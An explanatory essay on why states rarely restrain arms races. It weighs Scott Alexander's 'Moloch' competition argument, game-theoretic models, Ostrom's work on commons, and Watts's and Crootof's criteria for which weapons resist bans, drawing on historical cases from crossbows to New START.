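# Dual-Use Technology and the Moloch Problem: Why Some Weapons Resist Restraint in Arms Races

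## Arms races, restraint and dual-use technology

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons largely in response to each other. Governments have raced to build battleships, bombers and nuclear missiles, but they have also occasionally agreed to hold back. Some of those agreements have lasted more than a century, and others collapsed once a war began.

States seldom hold back from arming, which is puzzling because arming is expensive and rivals could often reach the same result without it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare arming to war, because both are costly ways of pursuing a dispute that the parties could settle by negotiation. Suppose two states equally share something worth 100. One could spend 5 on weapons and use its new strength to raise its share to 60, leaving it with 55 after the expense and its rival with 40. If the rival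 offered it 57 in return for a promise not to arm, the rival would keep 43. Both states would be better off because neither would have spent anything on weapons. Yet Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" in history, while arming goes on nearly everywhere.

The bargain could fail because a state could take its 57, break its promise and arm in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, since a state that wanted to prove its good faith could let inspectors in. They argue that a state may refuse inspections because inspectors may also learn where it is weak.

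The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. That was 2.5 percent of world economic output and, after inflation, 2.9 percent more than in 2024, the eleventh yearly rise in a row. SIPRI discourages the phrase "arms spending" in *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) because weapons usually account for a minority of the total. Much of the money goes on salaries, operations and buildings, so no set of treaties could save the whole sum.

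A rising military budget does not prove that an arms race is under way. Ukraine spent 40 percent of its economic output on its military in 2025 because it was fighting off an invasion. In an arms race, two sides build weapons in response to each other. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes the Cold War as the most dramatic case, in which the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 to 18,000 in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967 as the Soviet arsenal grew. Far fewer would probably have deterred a Soviet attack. Scholars disagree about whether such races cause wars. Some think each build-up makes the other side more afraid until one of them attacks, while others think the hostility comes first and leads both sides to build weapons.

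### The security dilemma

The two states in the example above wanted the same thing, but rivals can also end up arming when neither wants anything the other has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how this happens. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states seldom have that option, because much of what makes one state safer makes others less secure and leads them to arm. This problem is called the security dilemma.

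Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. Germany had both trade and colonies, and before the First World War it started building a powerful fleet, which frightened Britain in turn. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but he thinks the British often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany, whose colonies and merchant trade they could attack in any quarrel.

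The dilemma is more severe for states that stand to lose more by misjudging a rival's intentions. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait for a troublemaker to show its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it took precautions that threatened its neighbors.

Planners have sometimes written down this reasoning. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If both powers built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum favored building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

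### Restraint, arms control and norms

Restraint means not developing, holding or using a weapon that a state could have, whether because of a treaty, a tacit understanding or the state's own decision. Arms control is a narrower term because it requires an agreement between states, written or tacit, that limits the development, number, spread or use of weapons.

The line between the two can be hard to draw. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed back edge after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier they found with one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a historical survey for the American think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) class this as tacit cooperation on the battlefield, even though nobody negotiated it. They say the same of anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s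 and 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union held back without signing a treaty.

A norm is a shared expectation about what states ought to do, whether or not it has the force of law. It can apply in some settings and not others. Many states renounce the use in war of expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, but police forces and private gun owners use them regularly. A law without a matching norm can have very little effect. The 1907 Hague rules forbade the bombing of undefended cities, but air forces bombed them anyway in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds.

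### What an agreement can limit

Agreements differ in the stage at which they restrict a weapon. Some limit access to the underlying technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may develop nuclear energy with international help. Other agreements forbid possession of the weapon without restricting the technology. Any industrial country could make anti-personnel mines, but members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention may not produce, stockpile or use them.

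Rivals who will not give up a weapon can still agree to limit how many they have. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the treaty's expiry in February 2026 as the end of an era. Other agreements restrict only the use of weapons in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, but states that signed it could still own both.

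The number of parties also matters. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the ratio of battleships among a few naval powers, while the Ottawa Convention is open to every state. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements generally need simple rules, such as "no gas", because soldiers and governments must be able to tell at once whether the other side has broken them. The American and Soviet missile treaties worked for decades despite very complicated rules, but only two parties had to agree on those rules, which applied in peacetime.

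### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Most of what an army uses has some civilian counterpart, so the label is a matter of degree. The great powers of the 1920s limited battleships but never managed to limit aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked unlike any merchant ship. An airliner was similar to a bomber, and the factory that made one could soon make the other. Coe and Vaynman report that British officials complained in 1921 of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation".

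Artificial intelligence is at the far end of this scale. Scharre and Lamberth liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and think a pledge of "no AI" in war would make about as much sense as a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They still see room for restraint. Limiting a weapon is easier than limiting the technology behind it. States of that era never tried to keep chemistry out of war, but they did restrain two of its products, exploding bullets and (eventually) poison gas.

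### A mixed record

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed more than forty attempts at restraint, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They counted an attempt as a success if states held back in practice. Later events have made two of their verdicts outdated.

New START lapsed on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Russia then said that it would stay within them without a treaty as long as the United States did. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), no negotiations on a successor had begun by December. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised only a dialogue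 on nuclear risks and proliferation.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while its war lasts. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020.

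| Weapon | Restraint tried | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | Ban on use, 1899 | Yes, in war |
| Poison gas | Bans on use, 1899 and 1925; full ban, 1993 | Not in the First World War; largely since 1925 |
| Bombing of undefended cities | Ban, 1907 | No |
| Submarines | Rules on use, 1907, 1930 and 1936 | No |
| Battleships | Limits on number and size, 1922, 1930 and 1936 | Until the mid-1930s |
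| Biological weapons | Full ban, 1972 | Mostly |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Tacit US–Soviet restraint, 1970s and 1980s | During the Cold War; China tested one in 2007 |
| Long-range nuclear weapons | US–Soviet, later US–Russian, limits on number from 1972 | Mostly, but no binding limit since February 2026 |
| Blinding lasers | Ban on use, 1995 | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines | Full ban, 1997 | Mostly, but five European members had left by February 2026 |

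It is hard to find one feature of a weapon that explains the differences between these rows. Cruelty does not explain them, since nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas and several states insist on keeping them. Civilian use does not explain them either, since gas comes from the ordinary chemical industry, while the naval submarine had hardly any civilian counterpart.

A ban may have held only because no army much wanted the weapon, in which case the treaty did little. A list of attempts to limit weapons also leaves out those that nobody tried to limit, so it makes restraint look more common than it is.

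### Four explanations

Writers have offered four explanations for why some weapons resist restraint, and these can be combined. Competition may defeat restraint because a state that holds back loses ground to any rival that does not, a predicament the essayist Scott Alexander calls Moloch. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, on whose work Scharre and Lamberth build, give the most weight to military usefulness, arguing that states keep the weapons they need and give up the ones they can spare. Coe and Vaynman see the main obstacle as checking compliance, which is hardest where a technology has civilian uses or where inspections would expose a state's weaknesses. The fourth explanation, which Scharre and Lamberth also draw on, is that states hold back because they think a weapon is wrong to use or fear that the enemy would answer in kind.

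## The view that competition itself defeats restraint

The idea that rivals can compete their way into an outcome none of them wants is old, but its current name, Moloch, comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's 1955 poem "Howl", which blames Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for the prisons, factories and armies of the modern world. *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces Ginsberg's use of the figure to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, but Alexander thinks capitalism is only part of it. He argues that a system can persist even when everyone in it hates it, because each person is only responding to what the others do, and he calls the system a god to show that no one is in charge.

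He asks readers to imagine a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen could hate these rules and still obey them, because anyone who stopped alone would be killed.

Most of Alexander's examples, which he calls multipolar traps, are less contrived. Several competitors want the same thing, such as military strength. One discovers that it can get more by sacrificing something they all value, and it pulls ahead. The others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone. Then one of them finds something else to sacrifice. In his example of rats on an island, the rats that give up making art to spend more time looking for food outlive the rest, and after a few generations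 there is no art.

Arms races are the eighth of Alexander's fourteen examples. He writes that large countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defense, which in peacetime only takes money from everything else. A country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbor that spent more. Everyone would be better off with no armies at all, but no country can bring that about alone, so they all keep paying for "missiles that lie in silos unused". Alexander gives the subject only a few lines and discusses military spending as a whole, without asking why states gave up blinding lasers but kept submarines.

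### What holds the traps in check

Alexander gives four reasons why people have not yet lost everything they value. Resources are sometimes abundant, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the animals there live well until their numbers catch up. Cruelty is sometimes counterproductive, since a slave owner who never let his slaves eat or sleep would get less work out of them. Competition can also reward those who give people what they want, since companies need customers and politicians need votes. Finally, competitors can coordinate, which to Alexander means making an agreement and having a way to enforce it.

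All four have counterparts in military affairs. A rich state with no enemy nearby can do without a weapon. An army gains nothing from a cruel weapon that does not help it win. Voters may turn against a government that uses a weapon they find repugnant, and governments can sign treaties. Alexander puts his long-term hopes only in coordination, which is hard for states because there is no world government. A national government stops arms races inside its own country by keeping force to itself, and he expects that a truly effective world government would soon end military build-ups between countries. But he allows that people can coordinate without a government, as students do when they shun classmates who cheat, and a norm among states could work the same way.

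Alexander argues that technology weakens these checks because it keeps creating new advantages and new things to sacrifice for them. The invention of nuclear weapons, for example, forced countries to race to have enough of them. Drugs and tracking devices could remove the physical limits on how hard a master can work a slave, and robots could replace the slave altogether. If machines did all the work, companies would no longer need to please workers, and people without wages would not be customers either. A population that could copy itself quickly would use up any surplus. Alexander grants that the internet helps people organize, but he worries that it also lets them build systems, such as untraceable markets, that no authority could stop.

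He also does not think a society can save itself by opting out. If it banned research into biological weapons while others continued, it could only accept defeat, join the race or spend more and more on its defenses. His proposed solution is a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition.

### Arming as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed than that both did. A stag hunt differs in that each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The invented payoffs below make the argument easier to test, with higher numbers being better.

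| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both arm | 1 each | 2 each |
| One arms alone | 4 for the armer, 0 for the other | 3 for the armer, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If the rival arms, it gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is better in both cases, so both states arm and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. Better information would not help them, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by arming.

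Restraint is harder to sustain among more states. If a ban collapses when even one state arms, and each state independently holds back with probability 0.95, then the probability that all hold back is 0.90 for two states, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. For twenty states to have the same chance as two, each would need to hold back with a probability of about 0.995.

Real treaties depart from this arithmetic in two ways. First, states watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. The five European countries that have left the mine ban treaty all border Russia and left for much the same reason. Second, a ban can survive a violator, since most other members of that treaty have stayed in. The calculation fits best where a single armed state could threaten all the others.

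Having many participants also weakens each one's incentive for restraint, which Alexander illustrates with fish farms. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out their profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. An owner who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. His filter was saving the group $1,000 a month, but only $1 of that came back to him. In the same way, a small state in a large treaty may bear the full burden of giving up a weapon but get only a small share of the added safety.

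### When the game repeats

The best-known reply to Alexander is that rivals usually meet more than once. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point rebuttal on the blog Nintil, Artir argues that true one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, and that people mostly face the same partners repeatedly and learn to cooperate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that players in repeated dilemmas often succeed. According to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, scholars have sometimes modeled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each side has imperfect information.

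How much repetition helps depends on how much a state cares about the future and how soon it would catch the other cheating. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. At d = 0.8, a gain in the next round counts for four-fifths as much as the same gain now. Suppose each state follows what game theorists call a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until it discovers that the other has armed and then arming forever.

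A state that keeps the bargain gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 in each of the n rounds before its rival notices and 1 in every round afterward, which is worth (4 − 3dⁿ)/(1 − d). Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3dⁿ, which simplifies to dⁿ ≥ 1/3.

At d = 0.8, keeping the bargain is worth 15. Cheating is worth about 13.9 if it goes unnoticed for four rounds and about 15.1 if it goes unnoticed for five, so a state gains by cheating only if it can hide it for at least five rounds. A more patient state, with d = 0.9, would keep the bargain even if it could cheat unnoticed for ten rounds. With d = 0.5, two rounds would be enough to tempt it. Anything that helps a state hide its weapons, such as a civilian industry that looks much the same, raises n and makes restraint harder to keep.

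Permanent punishment is a strange threat because the punishing state's own payoff also drops from 3 to 1 forever. A milder threat can be enough when detection is quick. If a rival notices cheating after one round, the cheater has gained 1. It then loses 2 in one round of mutual arming, or 1.6 after discounting at d = 0.8, so it ends up worse off. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheater has gained 1.8 and would lose only 1.28 in a single round of punishment, so the punishment would have to last at least two rounds.

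Cooperation is only one equilibrium of a repeated game, so Artir overstates the case in writing that the equilibrium is to cooperate. An endless arms race is another, because a state that expects its rival to arm in every round gains nothing by holding back alone. Artir also assumes there will be a next round. A state that expects an invasion within the year will put little weight on later years. And if a weapon could win a war outright, a successful breakout (a secret or sudden dash for a banned capability) would leave the victim unable to punish the violator.

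### Arming as a stag hunt

Some governments would rather that neither side had a weapon than be the only one to have it, because a lead costs money, frightens neighboring countries and may not last. The stag hunt is the right model for these governments. It is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is worth 4p on average, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good when p is at least 2/3. Two states that trust each other this much will both hold back without punishment or an enforcer. If each thinks the chance is only even, both will arm even though neither wants anything the other has, which is the security dilemma.

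States need to trust each other more as their number grows. If one armed state is enough to leave every restrained state with a payoff of 0, a state in a group of ten must believe there is at least a 2/3 chance that all nine others will hold back. Each of the nine would then have to be about 96 percent likely to hold back, rising to about 98 percent for each of the others in a group of twenty.

Artir describes arms races in much these terms, although he does not use the name. He writes that there are two equilibria, a good one in which nobody spends anything on offense and a bad one in which everybody spends everything on defense. Writing around the end of 2015, he placed the world between the two and thought it was moving toward the good one, since nuclear stockpiles were shrinking, American military spending was falling as a share of the economy and some countries lived happily without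 armies. World military spending has risen every year since, and New START has lapsed. The reversal is consistent with his model, since lost trust is enough to move a stag hunt toward the bad equilibrium, but his optimism about the trend now looks misplaced.

He has a better argument about how people escape from bad equilibria. In the country of electric shocks, he suggests, somebody would eventually tell the family over dinner that the rules are absurd. The relatives would agree, since they think so too and do not expect to kill one another, and the idea would spread from household to household as people learned what the others already thought. In a stag hunt, a treaty can similarly show each government that the others also prefer restraint, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing unless someone enforced it.

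The game two states are playing depends on the weapon and on what their governments want. In Coe and Vaynman's example, each state wanted a bigger share, so gaining a lead over the other was worthwhile. A government that only wants its neighbors to leave it alone may have stag-hunt preferences, but its rival can see its weapons and not its preferences.

### Is competition as fierce as Alexander assumes?

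Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's pessimism comes from picturing nearly perfect competition. In economics, perfect competition means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full information, where no firm can charge more than its costs. Anyone there who spent effort on something other than winning would soon be gone. In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts this logic but concludes that competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything of value and plenty of value remains.

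States are far from perfect competitors. There are about two hundred of them, new ones seldom appear, and one that arms too little usually survives. Artir points to Canada and Mexico, which could not stop an American invasion but do not expect one. These examples count against Alexander's claim that a country risks invasion if it spends too little on defense. They are weaker evidence that states can agree to hold back, because a country that could never match its neighbor has little reason to try.

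Mowshowitz also observes that most military budgets seem to settle at a reasonable share of the economy. If competition had pushed spending as far as it could, every state would be spending the way Ukraine does in wartime. He adds that the United States long complained that its allies in Europe and Japan spent too little. They could do so partly because they counted on American protection and left the cost of a common defense to others. That is also a coordination failure, but it results in fewer weapons.

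These objections seriously weaken the claim that competition consumes everything, but they weaken the narrower claim about weapons less. A country can spend 2 percent of its output on its forces and still refuse to give up a single type of missile. A prisoner's dilemma also needs only two players. The American and Soviet governments were nothing like firms in a crowded market, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads.

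Artir also complains that Alexander puts several different problems under one name. Some of Alexander's traps come from bad incentives, while others come from ignorance, irrationality or human biology. Arms races can also have mixed causes. In the Anglo-German naval rivalry, Britain might have seen the threat its own fleet posed if it had understood the situation better, but it would still have depended on its shipping lanes.

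Artir proposes a contract for the fish farms that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed. An owner who refuses can expect nothing, because the lake stays dirty, while one who signs can expect $700 a month. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anyone who switches off a filter. States can similarly write a treaty that takes effect only when certain countries have joined, but they cannot copy the fines, which require a court that can make a powerful country pay.

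### Shared resources and states

The best evidence that people can escape such traps on their own comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that the users of an open pasture would inevitably ruin it, and many officials concluded that governments had to take charge. In her Nobel Prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) replied that whether people can change the rules of their own situation is a factual question whose answer varies from case to case. Farmers and fishers can talk to each other, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police deliberately keep apart.

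Her team screened more than 500 case studies for comparable information and ended up with 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the 44 fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how much they could take. No government managed any of them. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of these performed well, a higher proportion than among government-run systems.

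Ostrom looked for specific rules that went with success but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The systems that lasted did share some broader features. It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay. Most users had a say in the rules, and the monitors were either users themselves or answerable to them. Penalties for breaking a rule started light and grew heavier with repeated offenses. Her team found no group that used the grim trigger, the threat theorists had so often relied on.

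Ostrom and her colleagues isolated the effect of talking in laboratory experiments. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose return depended on what everybody put in. Standard theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared investment, although its members would have earned considerably more with 36. When they could not communicate, they put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they cut back and earned more, even though nobody could enforce a promise and standard theory predicted that talk would make no difference. Ostrom found, however, that the gloomy predictions held up well where people were strangers who could not communicate or make rules.

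Much of this carries over to states. Governments know each other, can talk at any time, and write the rules of their own treaties. They can also respond to a violation in proportion. Russia said it would respect the expired nuclear limits for as long as the United States did. This is the kind of conditional promise that fishers make to each other, and it does not need a court to enforce it.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Fishers can see one another's boats, while states hide their weapons. If someone overfishes, the others can respond next season, but a state that loses a war may have no later chance to respond. Local groups also operate under a government. Mansbridge (2010), in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, stresses that Ostrom wanted local groups to be part of larger structures, such as states, that can supply resources and coercion when local efforts need them. But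 states cannot appeal to a higher authority to enforce their agreements, as Keohane and Ostrom (1995) acknowledge in *Local commons and global interdependence*. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), count large resources that depend on international cooperation, such as shared rivers and seas, among the most difficult to manage.

Arms control offers far fewer examples of restraint than fisheries do. Coe and Dalton (2023) find comprehensive efforts to limit arming only among the major powers between the world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. Alexander would expect such efforts to be rare, but their rarity fits equally well with the view that states avoid agreements they cannot verify. Both cases involved only a few states, as we would expect if restraint is harder with more competitors. Bans on single weapons, such as expanding bullets, have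 sometimes held among many more states, but an army would be unlikely to win a war by breaking the ban on expanding bullets. Many states can probably keep a ban of that kind more easily than two rivals can keep one on a weapon that might decide the next war.

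## The view that states give up only weapons they can spare

Armies lose little by giving up expanding bullets, which may be the main reason that ban has held. A simpler explanation than Alexander's is that military usefulness decides the other cases too. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) quotes an early version of this argument, which M. W. Royse made in 1928 about the Hague peace conferences. The delegates condemned expanding bullets and free balloons but kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. Royse concluded that the law restricts a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

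Britain's conduct fits this rule. In 1899 its delegates argued that the army needed expanding bullets to fight resistance in the colonies. But the ban applied only to wars in which every participant had joined it, so Britain could sign in 1907 and still use the bullets in the colonies. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, thinks this limit probably explains why Britain changed its mind.

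### Six features of a weapon

Watts, who is also an army reserve lawyer, studied the history of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear arms. He found six features that made states accept legal limits ("regulation tolerance") or refuse them ("regulation resistance").

| Criterion | Example | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: how much the weapon helps an army | Incendiary weapons | Toward resistance, because they reach troops in bunkers |
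| Novelty: how new it is | Bombs dropped from balloons | Both ways: states banned them for five years in 1899, but four major powers did not ratify the renewal |
| Deployment: how widely armies have adopted it | Cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives | Toward resistance, especially in the United States, Russia and China |
| Medical compatibility: whether field hospitals can treat the wounds | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Toward tolerance, because surgeons cannot find them |
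| Disruptiveness: how far it threatens the existing order | The crossbow | Toward resistance, because such weapons nearly always reach the battlefield |
| Notoriety: how much the public abhors it | Anti-personnel mines | Toward tolerance, after long campaigns |

Watts thinks effectiveness probably matters most, and he distinguishes two kinds. A weapon may reach enemies an army otherwise could not, as a flamethrower does when it sends burning fuel around a corner inside a fortification. Aircraft and submarines did the same on a much larger scale, and states refused to give them up. A weapon may also be able to win a war or greatly shorten it, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. He thinks poison gas did poorly on both counts.

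Novelty is harder to interpret. Watts borrows from the historian Robert O'Connell, who argued that soldiers readily accept new weapons that resemble old ones, as a missile resembles a catapult shot, and distrust those with no obvious predecessor. Officers often attended the conferences that wrote the laws of war, so their distrust could influence the rules.

The criteria can also conflict. Poison should be easy to ban because it revolts people and doctors often can't treat it, but hard to ban because it can upset a political order by killing its leaders. Watts says the balance of features decides such cases, but he does not say how much each feature should count.

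### Substitutes, horror and practicality

Crootof looked only at bans and identified eight traits of the successful ones. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or has little military use. It also helps if another weapon can do the same job, if the prohibition is clear and narrow, if an earlier rule covers something similar, and if campaigners and the public care. Enough states must also commit themselves, including those that make and use the weapon.

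Claims about suffering do little by themselves, because campaigners have made them about nearly every weapon they wanted to ban. Crootof finds that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute at the time.

A state that accepts a ban loses the difference between what its army can do with the weapon and what it can do with the next best one. It may therefore find it easier to give up a deadly weapon that has a substitute than a fairly weak one that does something no other weapon can.

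Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists but sort the influences into two groups, desirability and feasibility. Under desirability, they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. Each government must also weigh how much it wants to keep the weapon against how much it wants to deny it to enemies. Feasibility is whether states that want restraint can achieve it. Besides the simple rules and small number of parties mentioned earlier, it depends on whether their forces can follow the rules and whether the states can check on each other.

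Military value is the most important part of desirability in this scheme. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use it to explain why states have been much more willing to give up gas than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause more suffering. But they also write that it is an oversimplification to say states can never ban a useful weapon. A government might accept some military loss to be rid of a weapon it finds horrible, provided its enemies give it up too.

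### Fragments, fire and lasers

The best cases for the view come from one treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts weapons only through separate agreements, called protocols, and every member must consent to a new one. A single government that wants to keep a weapon can therefore block a ban.

The first protocol bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments X-rays cannot detect, such as glass. Surgeons have to operate to find these fragments, so the victim goes on suffering long after leaving the fight. According to Watts, the negotiators had no significant disagreements about this ban. No army is known to have used such weapons widely, and they offered no special advantage.

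Incendiary weapons, such as napalm and flamethrowers, fared differently in the same negotiations. They cause severe pain, and their victims need intensive care and sometimes die long afterward. Britain had proposed a ban at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, and every state there reportedly supported it, but the conference collapsed. In the early 1970s many states again called for a ban.

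The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons restricts their use only near civilians and does nothing to protect soldiers. Aircraft may not drop incendiaries on a military target within a concentration of civilians, and ground forces may use them against such a target only if it is clearly separate from the civilians and the forces have taken precautions. Watts argues that states would have protected soldiers too if suffering had been their main concern, and that they kept incendiaries because few other weapons could reach an enemy in a cave or bunker. This is strong evidence that states give up only weapons they can spare, because they kept incendiaries for their usefulness even though the burns were horrifying and hard to treat.

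Blinding lasers took longer to ban. Sweden proposed a ban during the original negotiations, but governments disagreed about whether blinding caused unnecessary suffering. They also feared losing the lasers they used to measure distances and mark targets. The United States resisted any restriction until 1995. That year the convention's members banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, before any state had used one in combat.

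The protocol left armies with nearly everything else they wanted from lasers. They may still use lasers against optical equipment, and they do not break the rule if a lawful laser blinds someone by accident. They may also use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. American troops used these in Iraq in 2006 to stop drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. Watts adds that a blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, so it could not hit any target that other weapons could not.

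The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons probably makes military value look more decisive than it is, because any member can block a ban, including the state that values the weapon most. Its members could not agree to ban cluster munitions, for example, so willing governments banned them in a separate treaty in 2008, without the largest users.

### Crossbows and Japanese guns

Rulers have also tried to suppress weapons that threatened their own position, and the crossbow is the standard example. By the eleventh century its bolts could pierce the best armor, and soldiers needed little training to use it. In the usual account, Pope Innocent II banned it at the Second Lateran Council in 1139 because it let commoners kill knights, and armies ignored the ban. By the fourteenth century some cities required their citizens to own one.

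What the council decided is less clear. In one translation it condemns the art of "slingers and archers", and in another that of "crossbowmen and archers", but in both only when used against Christians. A Polish study of medieval Church thought, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, concludes that the ban covered both bows and crossbows and seems to have had little effect. Watts also reports a rival reading, that the council was banning bets on archery at tournaments, but says he lacks the background to judge it.

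The decree gives no reason for the ban. Scharre and Lamberth favor the political explanation, partly because medieval armies had long used ordinary bows without objection. But the decree also condemned archers, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. The crossbow is still good evidence that armies adopt an effective weapon despite moral condemnation, but weaker evidence about why anyone tried to ban it.

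Japan is supposed to be the main exception to this view. Watts describes an emperor who took control of all firearms to destroy them and protect the samurai, the warrior class, but Scharre and Lamberth say Japan never outlawed guns. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that took power in 1603, ordered gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607 and approved almost no orders except its own. From 1609 it paid them whether they made guns or not. Production fell to a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that rate, a century's output of small guns would have armed no more than 3 percent of Japan's half a million samurai.

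Both accounts draw on a single book, Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which is thin evidence for such a famous case. Even by these figures, Japan kept a small arsenal and continued to make guns.

In 1523 Henry VIII of England banned anyone who earned less than £100 a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later, at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. Japan, by contrast, had weak neighbors and, apart from one rebellion in 1637, no serious internal threat, so its rulers could neglect guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A weapon's military value therefore depends on both what it can do and the threats a state faces.

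### Rivals who want different things

A weapon's value also depends on what the other side has. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that American governments raced where they led and sought limits where the Soviet Union was strong. Their early proposals made this strategy too obvious. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs, with a promise to disarm eventually, while forbidding anyone else to build them.

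Later treaties looked fairer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. The START I treaty of 1991 required the Soviets to dismantle half of their heavy intercontinental missiles, a type the United States did not have.

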